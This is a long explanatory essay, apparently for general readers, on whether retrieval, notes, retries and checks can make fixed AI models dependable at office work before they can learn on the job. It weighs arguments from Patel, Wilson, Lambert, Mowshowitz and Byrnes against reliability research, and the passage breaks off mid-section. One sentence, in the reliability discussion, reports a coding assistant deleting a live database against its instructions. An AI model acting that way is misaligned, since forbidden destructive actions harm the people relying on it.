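# Can compute-heavy workarounds make AI reliable at knowledge work before it can learn on the job?

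## The question and the terms it needs

The AI models that companies sell for office work stop changing once their developers have finished training them. An assistant running on such a model might have edited fifty interview transcripts for the same podcast host, who has repeatedly corrected it to keep the jokes, cut the false starts, and never turn a guest's hedge into a flat claim. A human editor with that history would need little correction by now, but the assistant starts the fifty-first transcript with only its notes from the earlier fifty. If the notes omit the rule about hedges, the assistant starts without it, and if they state the rule badly, the assistant will follow the bad version.

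Developers have built many workarounds for this limit, and most of them use extra computation. The software searches old files, rereads notes, condenses long histories, tries a task several times and checks the result. The open question is whether these workarounds can make AI as dependable as a competent employee at office and professional work, or whether that has to wait for models that learn on the job.

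The transcript example resembles a real case. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described spending over a hundred hours on small AI tools for his own production work. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) He rated the models five out of ten at jobs like making automatic transcripts readable, and he kept paying a person to do that work because the person improves.

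### What stays fixed and what does not

A language model is a large network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights start out random. In training, a program feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights hold a great deal of information about the world, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls parametric memory. Developers then adjust the weights further, in large batches, to shape the model's behaviour, but do not change them after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, notes that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect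 on its weights.

Anything else the model uses must be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Anthropic puts the limit of its flagship models at a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes this hard limit from an effective window, often much smaller, beyond which the model reasons less well.

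The context window does not persist by itself either, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains that in a coding assistant, the software around the model reassembles the entire context for every call from the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The conversation looks continuous to the user, but it is one document that grows with each turn, and the software sends all of it to the model each time.

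Models can adapt to information in their context window without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. Patel reports that when he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. After he replaces them with his own text and shows the model what he wrote, its next suggestions are noticeably better. This improvement is lost when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, because the model has a huge store of knowledge in its weights and a large store in its context, but no pathway between them.

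An obvious remedy would be to go on training the model on each user's corrections. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task abruptly loses its ability at old ones. It happens because many abilities share the same weights. A training step on a new task moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on that task, and nothing in the step protects the rest. To a first approximation, the effect on an old task is

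change in old error ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

where η is the size of the step and each g is a gradient, the direction in which the error on that task rises fastest. If the two gradients point roughly the same way, the product is positive and practice at the new task also helps with the old. If they stand at right angles, the old error stays put. If they oppose each other, the old error goes up, and it goes up again with every further step.

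Experts disagree about how serious this still is. Transformer describes forgetting as just as inevitable in modern language models as in the toy networks where researchers first saw it over 35 years ago. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen takes nearly the opposite view in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, from May 2026. He points out that developers train large models in a series of very different stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Larger networks also forget less, in part because the gradients of different tasks are closer to perpendicular. Lampinen's view is more convincing, at least for training that developers plan and test in advance. Learning from a stream of corrections from millions of strangers raises other problems. Frequent updates, or separate ones for each user, are expensive and technically awkward, and some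 users would try to teach the model something vile. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, adds that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid if the model keeps changing afterwards.

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience without the loss of earlier abilities, by whatever mechanism. Learning in the weights means achieving this by changing the model's weights after its release. Writers often use the terms interchangeably, even though an assistant whose notes improved every week, and whose transcripts improved with them, would be learning continually without any change to its weights.

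A workaround is any method that makes up for a model's fixed weights from outside the model. Retrieval searches stored material and puts the relevant parts in the context window. Compaction replaces earlier text with a summary so that work can continue when the window fills up. External memory is a set of notes, logs or files kept outside the model for later sessions to read. Repeated attempts give the software or a person several results to choose from. Verification uses tests, proofs, other models or people to check the work before anyone relies on it. The software that provides these methods, along with tools and instructions, is called a scaffold, and a model in a scaffold that takes many steps towards a goal is an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical example. According to Anthropic, every session starts with a fresh context window, and what carries over is the instructions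 people write and the notes the model writes from their corrections.

### How the debate took shape

Researchers have worked on forgetting for decades, but the present argument dates from 2 June 2025, when Patel argued in his essay that AI would transform office work slowly, chiefly because it lacks continual learning. That August Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the problem might be easier than it seems. Later in 2025 Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel in the newsletter Interconnects, which Lambert writes, and called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel.

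Patel returned to the subject on 2 December 2025 in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he allowed another five to ten years for human-level continual learning. That month Brandon Wilson published "Schleppy AGI", an essay arguing that compute-heavy workarounds can make AI reliable at knowledge work before it can learn on the job. "Schleppy" means laborious, and Patel used the word in his December essay to describe the custom training a model would need for every small part of a job. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. In February 2026, Patel spent a segment of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Amodei on whether continual learning is necessary at all.

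### Three claims that people run together

Necessary for what? The participants often seem to disagree more than they do, because they are defending or attacking claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that AI is economically useful without continual learning. Hardly anyone denies this, but people differ about how large the effect would be. Patel expected AI to take over many tasks even if progress had stopped in June 2025, though he guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer also quotes, thinks that models stuck near the level of early 2026 would still have a transformational impact.

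A far stronger claim is that AI can match people in everything without continual learning. Some definitions rule this out. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. One is long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and retain it. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 57 percent overall and zero on storage. A system that scores zero on storage cannot score above 90 percent overall, however well it does on the other nine abilities. One of the storage tests fits the transcript assistant exactly, because it checks whether a system applies a particular person's rules and corrections consistently over time without a reminder.

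The claim in dispute, that AI can do reliable knowledge work without continual learning, lies between these. Reliable knowledge work means office and professional work with errors no more frequent or harmful than a competent employee's. Patel denies the claim, arguing that models cannot build up context as employees do. Lambert comes close to affirming it, but he expects systems with enough context to look just like continual learners, and he doubts that replacing people one for one is the right aim.

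Evidence for or against one of these claims is often weak evidence about the others. A firm can make money from an assistant whose every output needs a human check, so revenue does not establish reliability. A model that fails a memory test may still prepare a correct tax return if the files it is given contain the facts it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their score as a predictor of automation. In the Infinite Faculty essay, Lampinen argues that continual learning is important but concedes that a language model may still find something new in a field that a mathematician may pick up more efficiently.

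Patel's December essay defines AGI, for the sake of argument, as the complete automation of 95 percent of knowledge-work *jobs*. That is a higher bar than reliability at tasks somebody has already described, since most jobs include things that nobody has written down.

### What "human-level" and "reliable" could mean

It matters which human AI is compared with, and Patel uses two comparisons. For a small business's taxes, he asks whether AI can do as well as a competent general manager could in a week. For video editing, he asks whether an AI editor would understand his preferences and his audience after six months as well as a person would. A system could perform as well as a capable newcomer every day without ever matching a colleague with six months' experience. In work that depends heavily on local knowledge, the experienced colleague is the fairer comparison, because the employer would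 otherwise rely on that person.

"Reliable" is harder to define. Reports of AI performance usually give an average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this average leaves out most of what an employer would want to know. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they ask four more questions: whether the system gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it still works when someone rewords the request or a tool fails, whether it can identify when it is likely to be wrong, and how bad the consequences are when it fails.

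Two imaginary transcript assistants show how much these can differ when average accuracy is the same. Each gets 90 percent of its transcripts right. Assistant A handles nine kinds of interview perfectly and always fails at the tenth, panel discussions, where it attributes remarks to the wrong panellist. It gives those transcripts a low confidence and flags them for the host to check. Assistant B fails one time in ten at every kind of interview, with no pattern that anyone can find. When it fails, it drops a "not" and reverses what the guest said. It gives every transcript a confidence of 90 percent.

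Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcome as the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Assistant A therefore scores 1, while B, with p = 0.9 on every task, scores 0.64. If the host runs the same transcript through B five times, the chance that all five versions are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. A is always right on nine kinds of interview and always wrong on panels, so the host can be certain of the result in either case.

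B's inconsistency does have one advantage. Because B sometimes succeeds at every kind of interview, a host who can easily recognise a good transcript could run B several times and keep the best version. Repeated attempts wouldn't help A with panel discussions, which it always gets wrong.

The two assistants differ more in the severity of their failures than their safety scores suggest. To calculate safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity of the breach and subtract the product from 1. Minor harm has a severity of 0.25 and serious harm has a severity of 1. If each failed transcript counts as a breach, minor for A and serious for B, A scores 0.975 and B scores 0.90. That gap seems small when A's failure is a wrong name and B's is a published falsehood. The paper's example of a severe failure is worse than either, as Replit's coding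 assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall reliability score because many harmless runs would hide a rare disaster in that score.

Knowing when to ask for help also requires discrimination, which means having higher confidence when right than when wrong. B lacks discrimination even though it is perfectly calibrated, which is one standard measure of this ability. It reports 90 percent confidence on every transcript and is right 90 percent of the time, so its confidence doesn't help its host decide which transcripts to check. B's host has to reread all of them, while A's host rereads ten in a hundred.

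Real systems have improved much less on these measures than on average accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Over that period, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and very little on the general ones. Models became better calibrated and followed rules better. Their consistency hardly changed, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

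These results do not settle whether workarounds can make AI reliable, because the experiment used only one scaffold for each set of tasks and did not compare it with heavier ones that add notes, retries and checks. The metrics also lack a human baseline. Even a competent editor treats the same transcript differently on different days, so a consistency score of 0.64 is hard to judge until someone tests people on the same repeated tasks.

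How reliable an AI needs to be depends on who reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their faults because programmers review their output, and that an agent with a 90 percent success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone. Assistant B could therefore suit a host who reads every transcript before publication, but not one who publishes them unread.

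## The case that workarounds are enough

A host who has to read every transcript before publication is still doing part of the editor's job. Several writers think that, with enough workarounds, a model that can't learn on the job could take over that part too. Brandon Wilson's "Schleppy AGI" argues for this most directly.

Wilson starts from the premise that the goal is a level of performance. A podcast host needs accurate transcripts and doesn't care whether a human editor learned from experience or a program reread a file that morning. This premise holds for reliable knowledge work, because reliability depends on how few errors are made, not how they are avoided.

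He then observes that human memory is a collection of separate mechanisms. If so, engineers can work on replacing it one mechanism at a time. Partial substitutes for each already exist: context windows, notes, retrieval and the knowledge in a model's weights.

These substitutes are clumsy and use a lot of compute. An assistant could reread the style guide and all fifty past corrections before starting each transcript, produce four versions, and compare each with the recording line by line. Nobody would pay a person to work like that, but it becomes sensible for a machine when there is enough cheap computation. Wilson's last premise is that reliable office work is worth so much that companies will sell a clumsy solution as soon as they have one, so it will probably arrive before an elegant one.

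Wilson concedes that systems of this kind are brittle and that their errors compound over long tasks. He responds that compute is getting cheaper and that inelegant methods have worked before: Deep Blue won without playing like a chess master, and aeroplanes fly without imitating birds. This shows that a system can be inelegant and still succeed, and that brittleness may be a matter of degree, which money and effort can reduce. It leaves open how far they can reduce it, and a competent employee's error rate is a demanding standard to meet.

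### The comparison with human memory

The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) develops the comparison with the brain in more detail. People can hold perhaps ten items in working memory. A buffer, apparently in the hippocampus, keeps recent experience for hours to weeks. Long-term memory changes more slowly, over days. Evolution sets how intelligent people are in the first place.

In an AI, the context window corresponds to working memory and is vastly larger. Files of documentation correspond roughly to the buffer, and the training of each new model corresponds to evolution but is vastly faster. Only the slow update of long-term memory has no counterpart, and according to the post, a machine may not need one. People have to move things into long-term memory because so little fits in working memory, whereas a system that can hold a million tokens at once has much less need to. In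 a reply to a reader, the author adds that a person reads perhaps ten words a second and an AI something like 100,000, so for a machine, opening a file is closer to remembering than to reading.

This is a good argument about storage and speed, but it leaves out how the brain's parts work together. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns of neurons that overlap little, so a new memory does not overwrite the others. People also replay the memories that matter to them, and one reader of the post suggests that this amounts to constant retraining on a mixture of old and new, which keeps important things from being lost. An editor who has been told "you cut the hedge again" twenty times eventually notices hedges without having to recall those conversations. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly describes the benefit of learning in the weights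 as the ability to form new abstractions.

Wilson is right that human memory has separate mechanisms, but listing them leaves out how they interact, which engineers find hardest to reproduce. The case for workarounds therefore depends on whether an AI that reads very good notes very quickly can manage without that interaction.

### Notes for the job, new models for the skill

*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a simple routine. The model does a task with everything relevant in its context window. When it finishes, it writes a few short memories, such as the language a client prefers, that every later session will load. It also saves much longer documentation to disk for later sessions to search when they need it.

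The short memories would eventually fill the window, and the post estimates how soon. Take a window of a million tokens and reserve half of it for the task in hand. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of memories and the model does ten tasks a day, then

500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

pass before the space runs out. The post treats this as close to a worst case, since most memories could be pointers to longer files. At 1,000 tokens a day the same space lasts 500 days. Before then, a new and better model takes over the notes, compresses them, and carries on.

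The routine already exists in a rough form but, according to the post, does not yet work very well. To write a useful note, a model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy of itself will lack. The transcript assistant might write "be careful with hedges", which is enough while the host's corrections are still in its context window but nearly useless to a copy without them. Using notes is also hard. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from early 2026, tended to bring up any note at the start of its context, even when it was irrelevant to the conversation.

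The post proposes training models for both skills. A developer would have a model finish a task and write notes, then give those notes to a fresh copy and set it further tasks. The training would reward the combined result, with a small penalty for length. Most of the later tasks should resemble the first, but about a tenth should be quite different, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The post presents this as an untested sketch, though the method would require no theoretical breakthrough.

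According to the post, intelligence improves only with the next model, and an employer's notes stay out of training, which suits firms with confidential data. So a new release brings more general skill but no more familiarity with the employer. The host's fifty corrections remain a text file, though newer models may read it better. One reader suggests publishing working documents so that developers will include them in the next training run. That may work for a blogger, but a law firm can't publish its confidential documents.

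Another reader objects that context can teach a model the rules of chess but cannot make it play like the best humans, and that much specialised work depends on similar skills, which nobody can usefully write down. The author replies that a model could record its mistakes and the reasons for them, so that each fresh copy would play a little better. Both may be right, since a model could improve steadily and still never come close to the best players. But the chess example concerns world-class mastery. Notes could still be enough for a model to do the work of a competent employee in most office jobs, if those jobs depend more on knowing the facts of the case than on trained intuition.

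### Context that nobody has written down

Unlike Wilson, Nathan Lambert argues that the substitutes are better than they look and that people have given them too little material. In his Interconnects essay, he says he knows of nobody who has thoroughly digitised the context of their own job in a form a model can easily read. He used a model to estimate that everything he had published on Interconnects came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing context window without any extra system, but he had never tried putting it in one.

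Lambert thinks Patel's disappointing results come from using models to produce a single answer from a short prompt. He thinks complex work needs something more like a research project, in which several models search all of a person's recent work interactions before they produce anything. Lambert admits that without such memory features, the language models of 2025 were "hopeless" at continual learning. He expected the management of personal context to improve during 2026, and Claude Code's notes are an early example of this. He thought AI companies would need until 2027 to use that context well enough for in-context learning to feel like rapid adaptation.

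The best evidence for workarounds comes from programming. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested that AI had advanced quickly in coding because the codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that this concedes the point, since a new engineer may take six months to understand a codebase, while the model gets the same understanding by reading it. He added that a lack of experience at the company is not one of the main complaints he hears about Claude Code. His company sells Claude Code, but his reasoning is sound. Where people have written down what a worker needs to know, reading can replace a good deal of learning.

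Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* offers two estimates of how many tokens it would take to record other jobs. With two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each, a million tokens cover only about half an hour of computer work. Text is far more compact. Epoch AI supposes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds another 60,000. It rounds the daily total up to 100,000. Patel thinks a video editor becomes fully effective after six months, or about 130 working days, which would take 13 million tokens at that rate.

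That is thirteen times the largest window Anthropic offers. In a standard model, each token draws on all the tokens before it, so this part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Thirteen times the text makes it about 170 times larger. *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* (McDermott, Heath and Parhi, 2026) favours learning from an ever-growing context as a practical route to continual learning, but concludes that the standard design cannot do it over arbitrarily long histories. Lambert can answer that the model doesn't need all 13 million tokens at once if the software picks the right ones.

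Epoch AI's arithmetic raises a harder problem for Lambert. Two thirds of the daily total is silent thought, which no office software records. Editors, for example, rarely write down why they cut one anecdote and kept another. Amodei answers that a capable system would find out by studying past edits, reading what the audience wrote, and asking the host and staff questions. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that programmers have written down things that people in other jobs have not, and that those people could start. Lambert therefore has a strong case for jobs whose context exists somewhere in writing. For other jobs, the cost of the workaround should include the cost of producing that writing, which neither Lambert nor Mowshowitz estimates.

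### Rebuilding the work around the model

Mowshowitz also makes an argument that requires less of the technology. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, he argues that over time people would build around what models can do instead of giving up whenever AI fails to fit "human-shaped holes". In 2026 he predicted that if people had ten years to adapt to the systems available that February, they would automate a majority of the digital tasks in white-collar jobs, though he did not extend this prediction to whole jobs.

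Mowshowitz's reasoning rests partly on how little effort anyone has put in so far. Patel spent a hundred hours tinkering, while employers routinely spend months or years training a person, and some hires do not pay for themselves until long afterwards. Mowshowitz would bet that Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of a video editor's tasks if it got the human attention a new editor gets in six months and a similar amount of time were spent on editing skills. It would need copious notes and, for now, continual human supervision, so it would not yet meet the standard of a competent employee.

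Mowshowitz also suggests specific fixes. Patel complained that Claude Code would undo a hard-won optimisation once a summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz would put the reason in a comment beside the code, where the model will read it whenever it is about to change that line. Patel compares working with models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next. Mowshowitz replies that he could eventually write a program to make a robot play the instrument. This changes the task from learning a skill to building a tool, which he considers perfectly fair.

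The economist David Autor calls the general strategy "environmental control". Engineers simplify the surroundings until an inflexible machine can cope with them, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in a piece for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Assistant A, which always attributes remarks to the wrong person in panel discussions, is an easy case. If the host records each panellist with a separate microphone on a separate track, the assistant no longer has to work out who is speaking, so its worst fault disappears without it learning anything.

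*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this idea formally. It treats a job as a sequence of necessary steps. A firm can have AI carry out several consecutive steps while a person checks only the final output. In the model, that check takes the same effort however many steps come before it, and the only drawback of adding a step is a lower chance that the whole chain succeeds.

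Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person takes 30 minutes to check a report, that AI drafts a good one 95 percent of the time, and that each bad draft means another attempt and another check. The expected checking time is 30/0.95, or about 32 minutes. If AI also does the data analysis behind the report and gets it right 90 percent of the time, the probability that both steps succeed is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the expected checking time rises to about 35 minutes. The firm should hand over the analysis even if a person could do it more accurately in 20 minutes, because the handover adds less than four minutes of checking. If AI got the analysis right only half the time, the expected checking time would be about 63 minutes, and the person should keep doing the analysis.

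Demirer and colleagues found signs of this pattern when they combined data on which tasks people already do with AI and on the order in which workers perform them. Steps done by AI occur in unbroken runs far more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps, those next to steps done by AI are more likely to be done by AI themselves. Workflows also use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered among steps that aren't. These findings are correlations, and in one of the two datasets a language model supplied the order of the tasks. But the other dataset uses processes that practitioners had documented, and its results are in the same direction.

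Redesign makes Mowshowitz's prediction plausible. It only partly supports Wilson's conclusion, because the output's reliability depends on the person at the end of the chain, who must be able to recognise a bad result. Someone who reads a finished transcript without the recording will not notice that Assistant B has dropped a "not".

### From working parts to a reliable whole

A system can fail even if every function has a decent substitute, as the rule about hedges shows. For one correction to improve the next transcript, the system has to recognise it as a general rule, write it down accurately, find it at the right moment and apply it. If each step works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the correction takes effect only 81 percent of the time. Redundancy can raise that figure, for instance if a second model checks every transcript against the full list of rules. Because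 the whole can be less or more reliable than its parts, somebody has to measure the assembled system.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryArena*, did so with tasks whose later stages depend on earlier ones. In one set, an agent makes six purchases in separate sessions, and each has to be compatible with the earlier ones, as a stand has to fit a television. In another, it plans a trip for a group whose members join one by one, with requests such as having dinner with Rebecca on the second day. The agents could keep their whole history in the context window or use one of several memory and retrieval systems. Such methods score close to the maximum on older tests, which only require a model to recall facts from a long conversation.

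Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its full history in view, made 79 percent of the purchases correctly but completed only 12 percent of the sets. If the six purchases in a set were independent, that accuracy would complete about 24 percent of sets, so the dependence between purchases seems to have lowered the completion rate further. Every system had a success rate of zero on group travel.

Adding a memory system to a small GPT-5 model made it worse at shopping but better at long web searches, where the history had grown longer than the model could use. He and his colleagues think it did worse at shopping partly because memory systems return text in compressed or rearranged fragments, and partly because nobody had trained the model to work with them.

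These were small models or models from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 can do. The diagnosis also fits the recommendation in *Prosaic Continual Learning* to train a model together with its notes. But the experiment does show that good recall and good reasoning are not enough for dependable work, and Wilson spends the least time defending the assumption that they are.

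His first premises need little further support. The argument depends mainly on three empirical ones: that the parts can work together, that the unwritten portion of a job is either small or easy to write down, and that extra compute makes results more consistent as well as better on average. There is reason to doubt the third, because consistency improved so little in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

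One weakness in the premise about incentives is that the money that pays for workarounds also pays for research on learning in the weights. Amodei said in the same interview that existing methods might be enough and that there was a good chance continual learning by a single model would be solved within a year or two. If he is right about continual learning, there may be only a short time for workarounds to make AI reliable before it can learn on the job.

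## The case that learning on the job must come first

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will take over many separate tasks before it can learn on the job, but won't do whole jobs as well as people until it can. He held this view in a series of essays from June 2025 to August 2026, though his reasons changed.

### Feedback that never adds up

Patel's first reason is his own experience using models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. In his first essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he explains that these are short, self-contained jobs with text as both input and output, so they should suit a language model better than almost any other work. The models did them passably but never got better. His human editors became very good because they noticed small things for themselves, thought about what held the audience, and changed how they worked.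 They could also act on a general remark, such as that an episode dragged. Patel found no way to give a model that sort of feedback. He could only reword its instructions, which produced nothing like the improvement he saw in people.

Patel makes this point with his comparison to saxophone students who each get one attempt and have only written notes on the attempts before theirs. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he made the comparison stricter by supposing an infinite queue of students who write the notes themselves. He still thinks no text would let the next student play well on her first try.

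Developers can also teach a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Patel objects that somebody has to build a practice environment with automatic scoring for each small part of the job, which his editors never needed. A smarter model might turn his feedback into exercises for itself, but he thinks that would be very hard to get right.

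The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people learn in much the same way. They notice from a colleague's feedback or from the result that something went well or badly, and they adjust. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also guessed that some extra training on examples of Patel's podcast tasks, with a little reinforcement learning, would fix AI's problems with them, and that no company had yet made this easy. If so, the problems Patel found in his hundred hours of tinkering were due more to a missing product than to a limit of the technology. Still, Greenblatt's remedy changes the model's weights, so he and Patel agree that this job needs more than notes.

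### Too many small skills to train

Patel's second reason starts from a dinner conversation recounted in the December 2025 essay. A biologist said AI would struggle with her recent work, which involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

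Patel thinks the researcher missed what makes the biologist valuable. A model trained on her slides would be fitted to the way her laboratory prepares them, so it would need more training for another laboratory, and more again for her next small task. None of these tasks is worth a custom training run, whereas a person can learn each one from a brief explanation or a little practice. Patel says that a worker does a hundred things a day that need judgement and local context, and that these tasks change from day to day, so no fixed set of skills would cover even one job.

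Patel also sees a dilemma in AI companies' spending on practice environments bought from suppliers, which teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this spending is a waste if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But teaching a skill once to every copy of a model may be cheaper than having each copy learn it again at every customer, as Patel grants for browsers and other common tools. A company could therefore sensibly train its models in Excel and still expect them to pick up local habits later, which considerably weakens the dilemma but not his point about those habits.

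One reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes narrowing this gap by specialising models in stages. A company could train a general model for legal work, then for one country's law, then for one firm and finally for one department, and use retrieval and a long context window for the remaining details. This would help a large firm a good deal, but it would help the biologist less, because her tasks are far smaller than a department's.

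Patel dismisses as "cope" the idea that offices haven't changed more because firms are slow to adopt AI. He quotes a question from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes: how do skilled immigrants manage to fit into the economy straight away? If models were like people on a server, Patel argues, firms would take them on faster than they hire people, because a model could read a company's whole message archive in minutes. The comparison with human hires is less damaging to workarounds than he suggests, because employers have long-established routines for showing a newcomer around and, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out, hardly anyone has put the same effort into a model.

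By June 2026 Patel had added an argument about skills that developers can't train in advance. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he says that reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts at the same problem from the same starting point. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times and let a thousand agents work on it. Amazon would block a thousand bots that tried the same checkout, but a developer can build an imitation shop. Nobody can build an imitation of an election, a court case or the early years of a business, where the result arrives only once, months later. Patel concludes that AI will have to learn such things from small amounts of real experience. His argument is persuasive for the examples he chooses, which include Lyndon Johnson's skill at politics. It applies less to routine office work, because invoices and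 transcripts arrive every week and somebody usually finds the mistakes soon afterwards.

### Patel's dates

In June 2025 Patel said he would take an even bet on 2028 for an AI that could do his small business's taxes as well as a general manager, including hunting for receipts on different websites and pestering people for invoices. He chose 2032 for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Both dates rest on loose analogies. He thought AI in 2025 was about as good at using computers as GPT-2 had been at using language, and he noted that GPT-1 had come out only seven years before his essay.

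Patel expects AI to match a competent manager at a week-long, fiddly piece of office work four years before it can learn like an employee. The order of those two dates matters more than the dates themselves. The facts needed for a tax return mostly exist in documents, so Brandon Wilson would expect workarounds to be enough for this kind of work, and he and Patel hardly disagree on this example.

Patel's December 2025 estimate of five to ten years gives a range from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035, which is consistent with his earlier bet. He expected continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3. He thought some company would release a first version during 2026 and its rivals would soon copy it. He predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on the problem and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but would not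 have automated all knowledge work.

His essay of June 2026 is more hopeful. It sketches how continual learning might look at the end of 2027. An AI works beside someone for a week, and if it gets a thumbs up, the underlying model absorbs what it learned. Models in this sketch already improve mainly through experience after release, which is hard to reconcile with a wait until the 2030s. But Patel gave the sketch no probability and did not mention his earlier bets, so it is better read as a scenario than as a new forecast. In August he still described continual learning as a future development.

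A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, told Patel that continual learning was their only serious disagreement and gave even odds that AI would have it by the end of 2028. On this view, AI will first automate programming and then speed up all AI research, so that years of progress take months. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how learning works. His critic answered that writing code and running experiments faster would be enough to make continual learning arrive sooner, even if AI didn't make the discovery alone.

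### Why imitating a learner may not produce one

Byrnes has a more theoretical reason to doubt that a fixed model can do without learning. His standard for "real" continual learning is a system like AlphaZero, which started from random parameters and became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, finding strategies that nobody showed it. It has one rule for choosing the next move and another for permanently changing its parameters so that later moves will be better. Byrnes thinks a context window only keeps track of information, while learning also gives the learner new ways of understanding it. He says no system of notes could do for a 15-year-old what twenty years in a profession would.

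Language models get most of their ability by predicting text that people wrote, so a good enough imitation of people might include their ability to learn. Byrnes tests this idea with a thought experiment. One program learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps, adjusting its weights as it goes. Developers train a second network, of the type used in language models, to predict the first program's moves as that program learns, and then freeze the second network's weights. Byrnes asks whether the second network would keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the first program would.

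Byrnes argues that a frozen network can't imitate a program that learns, because it would have to reproduce, in its temporary activity alone, what millions of successive weight changes do in that program. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by searching through all possible programs until it found the learning program itself. A real network can only end up with whichever fixed set of weights comes closest. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate a man, Joe, as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but can't imitate his learning during that month, or at least not well enough to learn a field that is missing from its training data.

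Critics cited experiments in which networks trained on the learning histories of other programs seemed to have learned how to learn. Byrnes replied that in the cases he examined, the network never did better than the best play it had already seen, so it might have learned only the game rather than how to learn. The critic who had pressed this objection hardest rechecked one of the graphs and admitted misreading it. Critics also objected that current models are more than imitators because they have gone through reinforcement learning. Byrnes accepted that he had been imprecise about this. But those models' weights are also fixed once they are in use, which is the part of his argument relevant to workarounds.

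### Can a model teach itself with notes?

The natural reply is that a model can write things down. Each time the software runs a language model, the model produces one token, which the software adds to the text before running the model again. A model that has just tracked down a bug could leave a note on where to look for similar ones, and later runs would benefit.

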